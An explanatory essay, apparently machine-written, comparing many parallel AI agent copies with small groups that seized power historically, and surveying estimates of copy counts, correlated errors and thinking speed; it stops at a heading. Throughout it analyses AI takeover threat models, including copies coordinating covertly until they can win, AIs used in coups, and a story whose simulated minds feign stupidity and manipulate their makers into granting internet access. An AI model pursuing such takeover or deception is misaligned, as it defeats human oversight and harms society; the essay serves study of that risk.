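# Many Parallel Copies of Capable AI Agents Compared with Small Groups That Seized Power in History

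## What is being compared, and why

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) can train a model once and then run thousands or millions of copies of it at the same time. Each copy can have its own task, work faster than a person and exchange messages with the others. Some writers on AI risk argue that such copies could take over whole societies, and they draw part of their evidence from history. Expeditions that set out with a few hundred Spaniards brought down the empires that ruled Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, and small groups of army officers have since overthrown governments in many countries. Takeover here means that a person, a group or an AI gains control of a society against the will of those who held it. Whether the comparison is sound depends first on what a copy is.

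### One set of weights, many copies

The AI in question is a large language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that determines how it behaves. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, examines how this model would run on one rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The chips have to read the weights from memory to write each new token, which is slow, but one reading can serve many users. The rack therefore advances many sessions together, one token each. In Epoch AI's theoretical calculation, where each session starts with 8,000 tokens of text, total output rises until about 870 users share the rack. Beyond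 that point, the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, and extra users only slow everyone down.

Those 870 sessions share the model's weights, but each has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results that holds the model's working record of the text so far. In Epoch AI's example, each cache takes about 280 megabytes and the shared weights take 500 gigabytes. The cache grows with every token. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling this kind of work, gives 10 gigabytes for a single session of 64,000 tokens on another model, Hy3. When the caches outgrow the chips' memory, the server has to drop some sessions and recompute their caches later. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) treats this problem as inherent in running so many sessions at once. Longer texts also require more arithmetic, which reduces Epoch AI's 870 users to 130 at 25,000 tokens per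 session.

A company that wants more copies loads the same file of model weights onto more chips. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one router sends each request to one of many groups of chips. The system in *WarmServe* (2025) loads weights onto idle chips before a burst of requests arrives.

Engineers call each of these groups of chips an instance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a physical instance, which is a particular piece of hardware running the model, and a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. In the takeover argument, a copy (or instance) of an AI model means a virtual instance, or one running session. The session is the more useful unit for questions about power because each one has its own task and memory, although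 all of them share the same weights.

Copies start out identical and respond to the same text in much the same way, apart from chance in the choice of each token. They begin to behave differently once their caches fill with different text, as when one is asked to test a program and another to search the web. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so what a copy learns stays in its own session unless the copy records it or sends it on. Systems of the kind *Vesta* describes keep old caches in shared storage, so a new session can take up a long history without recomputing it. An operator could in principle brief one copy at length and start a thousand from that point, in which case they would diverge only after the briefing. Ending one session does not affect the others, and an operator can start a new copy to replace one that has ended, which no human expedition could do for its dead. *The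 Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that for a model that identifies with its weights, the end of one instance need not be the end of all.

An agent is a copy that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a program. Large groups of agents already exist. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026, 10,000 agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, and the company's mathematicians directed them. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 agents took part, each produced about 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million English words, in 88 hours. How much such large numbers of agents help is disputed. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI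 Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel brings dramatic gains in capability.

It is also unclear how many actors 10,000 agents amount to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. Somewhere along the chain, an AI that nobody can identify uses a defence contractor's network without permission. To know whom to sanction, courts would need to decide whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. The paper proposes counting each persistent entity with a stable and coherent set of goals as one agent, however many sessions or models it comprises. By that test, a million copies would be a single actor if they shared one goal, but many if their goals clashed.

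Computing power, or compute, limits how many copies of a model can run at once. Training compute is used once, to make the model, while running compute is needed for as long as each copy works. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that running OpenAI's GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It also estimates that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's chips were running models at the time, with the rest used for training and experiments.

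Training a leading model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it, and much of the same hardware can do both jobs. Whoever has just finished training a model therefore has the hardware to run a great many copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of millions of copies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), and other estimates run to hundreds of millions.

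### "More power than the rest of the world combined"

Daniel Kokotajlo made an early version of the comparison with conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research project AI Impacts. He was answering a view he had heard from other people who think about AI risk, that one party needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. On this view, the party must either start out with enormous power, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everybody else for a while. An AI might grow that fast if it improved itself rapidly in one place. But people who held the view expected rapid progress to spread across many firms and countries, so they thought it unlikely that any single AI would get far enough ahead.

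Kokotajlo counters that small groups have conquered large parts of the world while holding a tiny share of its resources. They needed some lead in technology and in strategic and diplomatic skill, but not a large one.

This logic is sound, because a single genuine counterexample refutes a claim about what a takeover requires. But a counterexample does not show how often such takeovers happen. Kokotajlo concluded only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than some people think, given mildly favourable circumstances. He warns at the start of his essay that the cases do not prove anything about AI.

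Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, but by the final assault on the Aztec capital he led a huge army of local allies. One could therefore defend the older view by arguing that he had superior power, or something near it, at the decisive moment. Superior power would then be required by the end of a struggle but not at its start. For AI the start matters more, because people who want to prevent a takeover have to judge the danger from what the copies hold at that point.

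*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with coining a related term, decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses the term in a military sense, to mean that competitors are "greatly militarily outmatched". In Kokotajlo's account of the conquests, these two meanings differ, because a party can have enough of a lead to win without outmatching any rival in total force at the start.

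Some arguments that AI could take over don't rely on this history. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky treats the total number and resources of AIs, compared with those of humans, as the relevant measure. He argues that AIs with only human-level ability could come out ahead, since they could outnumber people and earn money to rent or buy more chips. Kokotajlo, by contrast, holds that AIs wouldn't need such superiority to take over.

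Different evidence would weaken each argument. If running copies turns out to cost far more than Karnofsky assumed, his case weakens but Kokotajlo's stands. Only Kokotajlo's case weakens if the Spaniards owed their victories mainly to smallpox. The contrast also clarifies what "small" means here. The comparison calls both millions of copies and a few hundred men a small group, so the word has to refer to the share of a society's power that a group holds at the start rather than to its head-count.

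### Who seizes power, and from where

Discussions of AI and small groups often conflate two questions. The first is whether the copies could themselves be the small group, pursuing ends that no human gave them. The second is whether a few people could seize power by using the copies as a workforce. Amodei separates these questions. He asks the reader to imagine that a "country of geniuses", 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would want to know what this country intends, and whether a dictator or a rogue company built it and controls it. If so, the country's own intentions would hardly matter.

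The obstacles differ too. Copies acting for themselves have no bodies, run on servers that people can switch off, and would have to agree among themselves. A president or a company chief with obedient copies already has legal standing, buildings and bank accounts. Such people have traditionally lacked enough willing helpers, and obedient copies might fill that gap.

In practice, one kind of takeover could turn into the other. Kokotajlo sketches a conflict in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups using AI to seize power, argues that a coup would give an AI with its own aims its best opening, because the plotters would have to trust it with the seizure and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. But the commenter also says that if AIs took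 over a country on instruction and then handed it to the person who gave the order, the work of making them obedient would seem to have succeeded.

Small groups have historically taken power in two main ways. In conquest from outside, the group brings its own force and holds no office in the state it attacks. In seizure from within, people who already control part of a state's hard power turn it against the government. Hard power is the ability to compel others by force or by control of what they depend on. The standard example of seizure from within is the coup, an illegal seizure of a state's executive power by people inside its own apparatus. Because of that last condition, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which takes its definition from the political scientists Powell and Thyne, concludes that AI systems can contribute to a coup but cannot turn an event into one merely by coordinating.

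*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is less strict. It cites the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, as a precedent for sudden AI takeover, and suggests that an autonomous AI might one day arrange something similar by remote coordination. The parallel skips a step, because Chile's officers already had the country's weapons and a chain of command, while copies that can only send messages would first have to obtain something equivalent.

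Whether conquest or a coup is the better parallel for AI depends on where the copies are. Amodei's imaginary country is a foreign power, so conquest is the natural parallel. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to spread AIs through the economy, where they may help run firms and operate military drones. AIs in that position would resemble insiders, and we would learn more about them from past coups than from the fall of the Aztecs. Slow change fits neither parallel. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now erode more often through executives enlarging their own powers than through classic coups. The paper describes an AI counterpart in which officials still sign decisions while machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible.

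### What a thought experiment can do

No population of AI copies has taken over a society, so much of the argument relies on thought experiments. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that humans, for some reason, keep building AI systems with human-like skill in research and planning, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then works out what would follow. A reader can check each step and see which assumptions the conclusion depends on, such as the number of copies or their ability to find servers safe from shutdown.

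The exercise cannot show that the premise is true. Karnofsky's premise includes coordination among the copies, so the objection that they would quarrel disputes the premise rather than his reasoning from it. Amodei's "country" of geniuses also implies a government and some common loyalty, and a datacentre full of copies may have neither. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, since the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

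He is more critical of other people's thought experiments. He thinks pessimists who say training will inevitably produce power-seeking AI have mistaken a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions for a proof. He singles out the assumption that a model must pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, which doesn't match what his company's researchers have found. His warning about vague arguments applies equally to claims about what copies could achieve, including his own.

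All these arguments concern what copies could do if they tried. Whether they would try is a separate question, and writers disagree about how much can be settled without answering it. The Cold Takes essay argues that anyone who accepts that AIs could defeat humanity should be worried even before analyzing how an AI might come to want to. Amodei thinks his country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he says that whether it would choose to is the crucial question. He rejects both the view that trained models could never do this unprompted and the view that they inevitably will. His evidence on this question is the deception, blackmail and scheming that AI systems have already shown.

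## How many copies can run at once, and what the number is worth

### Karnofsky's population

Karnofsky bases his claim that AIs of merely human ability could outnumber people on a calculation in Cold Takes. He imagines an AI system that appears around 2036 and can do more or less anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He estimates that whoever had just trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

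The calculation divides the training compute by what one copy uses in the chosen period:

N = C / (c × T)

Karnofsky's footnotes put the compute used for training at 10³⁰ operations and the compute needed to run one copy at 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the developer could run about 317 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. He puts this at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he takes to be about 5 billion. The copies would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

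Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky departed from its central estimates to picture an early arrival. He assumed that running each copy takes about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training compute is about ten times the report's projection of what would be available in 2036. Changing either input tenfold changes the population tenfold, so if each copy needed ten times as much compute to run and nothing else changed, the population would fall to 32 million.

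The formula gives a total amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on hardware speed. A developer who took a year to train the system could run 317 million copies. One who finished the same training in 100 days must have hardware 3.65 times as fast, which could run almost 1.2 billion. Both figures are somewhat too high, because Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical speed when running models.

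### Estimates from real models and chips

Other forecasters applied the same reasoning to particular models. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, each producing 10 words per second. For GPT-6 he expected 30 million. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote of perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". Amodei's estimate of millions of copies also assumes that the chips used to train a model are then used to run it, and he says the number matches projected computing clusters for about 2027. His "country of geniuses" with 50 million people is a separate image, and he gives no calculation for that number.

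Karnofsky's formula gives a similar answer with inputs closer to today's. Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens per second. At its estimate of 100 to 600 billion operations per token, a copy of GPT-5 working at that pace would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, which is 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky assumed. Training runs are also much smaller than he assumed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future, puts the training of a fictional company's late-2025 model at 10²⁷ operations. With these inputs, the formula gives between 6 and 38 million copies running for a year, assuming no chips sit idle.

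The scenario's own counts are lower because the company also uses its chips for other things. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of superintelligent AI on 6 per cent of its computing power. Those copies would think 50 times as fast as a person, and in principle the company could run more copies at a slower speed.

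In October 2025, Epoch AI instead started from the amount of text that OpenAI's chips were producing. Using both the company's hardware and ChatGPT's traffic, it estimated about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens it takes to replace a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI's output would equal the work of 80 million people. But on software tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and reached a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

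Epoch AI also tried the older method of dividing computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and got about 100,000 workers. It says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although its figures differ by a factor of about 70. Even the smaller gap is a reason to distrust population estimates based on the brain, including Karnofsky's.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, give a newer estimate that covers the whole world's hardware. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve. With the most capable models available in October 2026, the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, which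 would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees if they ran continuously. A week of continuous running equals 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so this range corresponds to about 33 to 167 million agents. The cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro would allow about 1.9 billion.

Running the 300 million copies Karnofsky imagined may therefore be possible well before 2036. He gave them all to a single developer, though, whereas Li and Bye count chips that belong to many companies and governments. He also assumed that each copy could do whatever a remote worker can, but Li and Bye compare only hours and note that the quality of agents' work varies.

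| Source | Computing power counted | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | One developer's training compute, around 2036 | A copy running for a year | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | A person's eight-hour day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| AI 2027, 2025 | 6 per cent of one company's compute, end of 2027 | A copy at 50 times human speed | About 1 million |
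| Amodei, 2026 | The resources used to train one model, about 2027 | A copy at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | AI chips made worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | An agent running without a break | Tens to hundreds of millions |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ because they count different hardware and because models differ in size. Writing one token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses for that token, and many models leave most of their weights unused at each step. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has roughly 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion at a time, which alone makes its estimate uncertain by a factor of six.

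Long reasoning further reduces the number of copies that can run at once. Current models reason at length before they act, and every token takes computing power. In the METR tasks, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as Epoch AI attributes to a person thinking for the same hour. Agents also process long inputs. In the real coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays, the median input is 88,000 tokens, and one in twenty exceeds 404,000. At that length, far fewer sessions fit on the same chips.

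The number of agents per chip also isn't fixed, because an operator can run more agents slowly or fewer agents quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis therefore sets a minimum speed and counts how many agents a system can sustain at it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the minimums are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. On this benchmark, the hardware news site Wccftech reports, Nvidia measured 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, against 1.4 for the older H200. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world's stock in January 2026, but the H100 is an older chip than the H200 or the GB300.

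Estimates of hardware capacity also don't account for how owners want to use their chips. Training and experiments take up many chips, and serving paying customers takes up many of the rest. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a rough calculation on the personal website 01.me, estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, partly by calculating how many AI "salaries" the industry's revenue of about $90 billion would cover.

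For the takeover argument, one model's share of the chips matters more than the world total, since copies of rival models may not share goals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top labs. That could change within a few years, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold annually in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025.

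Karnofsky thought his population of 300 million copies might quickly grow to billions, as the copies paid for more chips and found ways to run more copies on each one. But money would help only to the extent that there were chips to rent. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Even at that rate, a sudden population of rich copies would at first have to outbid other users.

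Getting more out of each chip looks more promising. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This supports Karnofsky's feedback loop, although we can't tell from one year's gain how long such gains can continue.

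### What one more copy adds to a shared judgement

A head-count treats every copy as a separate mind. Suppose that an operator asks thousands of copies whether a plan will work and averages their answers. If their errors were unrelated, the errors would tend to cancel out, and each additional copy would make the average more reliable. But copies share weights and so tend to go wrong together, and such correlated errors do not cancel. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number, meaning the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

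N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the copies always err together. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is about 1,001 and the effective number is about 10. The first copies add most of the benefit. At this correlation, ten copies are equivalent to 5.3 independent judges and a hundred to 9.2. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a million copies would be equivalent to only about 10.

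Kohli (2026) measured such correlations between different language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent, even allowing for some questions being harder than others.

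The overlap was clearest on the 51 questions that all nine models got wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, with effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed. If the models share a reading that differs from the human majority's, it counts as a shared error. The same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, so their errors also overlap, but less.

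The pattern also holds for questions of law, which leave less room for interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Part of that gap comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, which would not happen among copies of one model.

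Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public set of test results, 71 on another and 20 on a set of résumés. Pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, and more accurate models agreed more. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

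All these studies compare different models, and copies of a single model have even more in common. Kohli ran the main test with random token sampling turned off. Under that setting, nine copies of one model would give practically the same answer to the same question, so their effective number would be close to 1. An operator can make copies less alike by turning random sampling back on or by giving them different documents and tools. Changing the wording or the randomness for the whole panel made little difference in Kohli's tests, so providing different information is probably the better way to get a second opinion from the same model.

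### Separate tasks and repeated attempts

The limit of 1/r applies only when copies pool their answers to one question. If 10,000 copies translate 10,000 different documents, the operator receives 10,000 translations. Even if all of them mistranslate the same rare word, each copy still adds useful work. Much of the work Karnofsky imagines is of this kind, such as writing software, trading in many markets or searching many computer systems for weaknesses.

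Progress can grow more slowly than output. In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because the scenario assumes that other bottlenecks remain and that extra programming helps less and less. Managing so many agents also takes resources.

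Correlation also makes the number of successful tasks less predictable. If each of 10,000 copies has a 90 per cent chance of completing its own task, about 9,000 will succeed on average, whatever the correlation. If failures were independent, the total would typically vary by about 30. With a correlation of 0.1, it would typically vary by about 950, and thousands of copies would sometimes fail together. A defender who found a trick that fooled the model could use it against every copy, whereas a trick that fools one soldier may not fool another.

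Repeated attempts at a single task lie somewhere in between, because one success is enough. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand make success almost certain. Now suppose that the 1 per cent is an average over ten equally common kinds of problem, and that the model solves one kind in 10 per cent of attempts and never solves the other nine. The correlation between attempts is then only 0.09. A hundred copies will almost always solve a problem of the solvable kind, but their chance of solving a problem picked at random is about 10 per cent, and more copies can't raise it above that.

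Still, repeated attempts can achieve much more than majority votes when someone can recognise a correct answer. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for the majority vote. The exam offered no way to tell which model was right, but some other tasks do. A computer can check a formal proof, and a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. For such tasks, thousands of varied attempts are worth far more than ten, provided the model can find a solution at all.

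Decisions about when to act are harder to check in advance. Karnofsky compares the copies to a revolutionary movement that mostly behaves itself until it sees a real chance of winning. If the copies misjudge that moment, they may reveal themselves and get no second attempt. Polling a million of them about the timing would be little safer than polling a hundred.

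## What faster thinking adds, and what limits it

Extra copies help with work that an operator can divide. They help much less when each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in a long calculation or a negotiation. An agent that works ten times as fast finishes such a sequence in a tenth of the time. Ten agents at normal speed can't match it, because at each step nine of them would be waiting for the other one's result.

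Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains the difference in terms of a task's critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. No number of processors can finish a task faster than its critical path allows. Adding a long list of numbers has a short critical path, since many processors can add pairs at the same time and then add the results. The critical path is long when calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity, because each position depends on the last.

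According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. The notes suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can by doing the group's tasks one at a time. A group may still benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches, but copies of one model start with less of that variety.

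### Imagined speeds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote a story about thinking speed, "That Alien Message" (2008), in which simulated people represent an AI and the makers of their simulation represent us. On the people's Earth, where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code that contains pictures, one every ten years. The people eventually work out that they live in a computer simulation and that its makers, who think far more slowly, are trying to teach them the word "rock". The people pretend to be stupid, study the makers' psychology and talk them into granting internet access. Then they trick someone in the outer world into mixing proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. From the makers' first words to the end, three days pass for the makers and half a billion years for the people inside, which implies that the people think about 60 billion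 times faster.

The story can't show what speed achieves by itself, because its humans are also cleverer than the makers and cooperate for millions of years. Yudkowsky's moral is about intelligence. He argues that even Einstein extracted very little of what could be learned from the available evidence. But the story does illustrate one drawback of speed, the long waits, which most of its humans spend frozen while a crew of nine keeps watch.

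In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed from cleverness and defines a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom also says the 10,000-fold mind could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That estimate is somewhat high, since a cup dropped from a metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would be 75 minutes at that speed.

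Bostrom concludes that a fast mind would prefer digital work and the company of other fast minds. Distance would also matter more. At a million times human speed, sending a signal around the world would seem to take about as long as flying around it by jet takes us, so the members of a fast team might want to run in the same building.

Amodei assumes much less, a model that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world, or the software the model uses, may slow it down. Later in the same essay he says that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than people, yet he assumes his imaginary country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Even at ten times human speed, a 40-hour week of work would take four hours, and at 100 times, a year of continuous work would take less than four days.

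### How fast agents work now

OpenAI's mathematics run of September 2026 gives a rough measure of current speed. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, their 130 billion output tokens would average out at:

130,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens per second per agent

The actual rate must have varied. An agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish, and OpenAI switched to a newer version of the model partway through. According to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it also moved agents from other problems during the run, so fewer than 10,000 may have been working early on. In that case, each working agent wrote faster than the average suggests. But the token total may include other groups of agents that tried the same problem, which would make the rate lower.

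The average agent wrote 41 tokens per second, or about 1,850 words a minute. That is about 12 times as fast as people talk (around 150 words a minute) and 46 times as fast as they type (around 40). Much of what an agent writes is reasoning, so human thinking speed is a fairer comparison. At Epoch AI's rate of 380 words a minute for human thinking, the agents were about five times as fast.

The number of words an agent writes is a poor measure of its progress, though. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do software work that would take a person an hour. At 41 tokens per second, that would take between 41 minutes and nearly seven hours, so an agent can write five times as fast as a person thinks and still take longer to finish the same task. The model in the mathematics run was far more capable than GPT-5 and may have needed fewer tokens for the same work, but we can't tell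 how many from OpenAI's figures.

### Trading copies for speed

An operator can make one copy faster by spreading its calculations over more chips, which leaves fewer chips for other copies. *What will GPT-2030 look like*, a 2023 forecast, gives the rule that k³ copies can be swapped for one copy that is k² times as fast. If k is 5, the operator gives up 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast, and total output falls to a fifth.

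In the forecast's scenario, a developer in 2030 could run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed and complete 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. According to the forecast, the developer could instead run copies at 125 times human speed and complete 360,000 years of work in three days. But under the forecast's own rule for trading copies for speed, the same chips would support only 14,400 copies at that speed. Those copies would complete 14,400 years of work in three days and would need 2.4 months to complete 360,000.

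The rule is probably too optimistic. If speed were as cheap as the rule implies, companies could serve their models much faster than they do. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, attributes the limit on speed mainly to the time chips spend communicating. Chips running the same copy must combine their partial results about four times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer as more chips join. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the copy slower.

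Erdil calculates top speeds of 106 to 215 tokens per second for five models on Nvidia's H100 chip. These are only 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the set-ups that Erdil considers efficient. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights are public, the efficient set-up uses eight chips to serve 58 sessions at 61 tokens per second each. The fastest set-up uses 48 chips to serve a single session at 122 tokens per second. Doubling the speed reduces the number of sessions per chip by a factor of about 350. This is an extreme case because the calculation of top speed ignores cost. An operator who accepted slightly less speed could run many more copies.

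Measured in words, those top speeds are 13 to 26 times the human thinking rate, near the lower end of Amodei's range. They already assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Erdil finds that each generation of Nvidia chips has raised speed by only about 25 per cent at a given cost per token, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take about ten generations. Developers who make a model more capable by making it larger also give up some speed. Among models that use all their weights for every token, one with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed.

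### The part that thinking can't shorten

Even a very fast agent speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers with many processors, gives the gain for the whole project:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes into thinking, s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. If 90 per cent of a project is thinking and thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project speeds up about 9 times. If 99 per cent is thinking, it speeds up about 50 times. The project's speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Bostrom's 10,000-fold emulation would finish the first project only slightly faster than an agent with a hundredfold speed-up.

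The shares of thinking time in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on the kind of project.

| Project | Time at human speed | Share spent thinking | At 10 times the thinking speed | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | 100 hours | 95% | 14.5 hours | 6 hours |
| An experiment on growing cells | 10 weeks | 20% | 8.2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Winning a political ally | 30 days | 10% | 27.3 days | 27 days |

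Faster thinking speeds up programming more than experiments on cells, because a programmer has to wait only for tests to run, while cells take just as long to divide however fast the experimenter thinks. Recruiting an ally also takes time, because the ally has to consult other people and may want to see a promise kept before joining.

Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, applies the law to a sealed room in the anime series *Dragon Ball Z* where a year passes for every day outside, and finds few uses for it. Google's programmers could emerge after one day with a year's worth of improvements to Android, but someone would still have to test the software, review it and deliver it to customers. Nobody could run a clinical trial from inside the room. Gwern argues that an AI is better placed because it can communicate with the outside world as it works and turn to another task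 while it waits. Switching tasks increases the total work done, but the waiting project doesn't finish any sooner.

A good planner may remove some of the slow steps. Sandberg points out that people often get around a hard calculation by reframing it or accepting an approximate answer. Similarly, an agent might replace an experiment with a simulation, or choose its experiments so well that it needs fewer of them. Having many copies can also help, since a thousand copies could approach a thousand possible allies in the same week and drop those who hesitate. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, so it understates what an agent can gain by changing those steps.

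Research can also run out of easy gains. *AI 2027* measures the speed of AI research with a multiplier that includes the time experiments take. *AI 2027* considers a line of research that would reach its limits after five to ten years at the normal pace. With a multiplier of 100, it would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and further speed would then add little.

### Slow institutions and slow opponents

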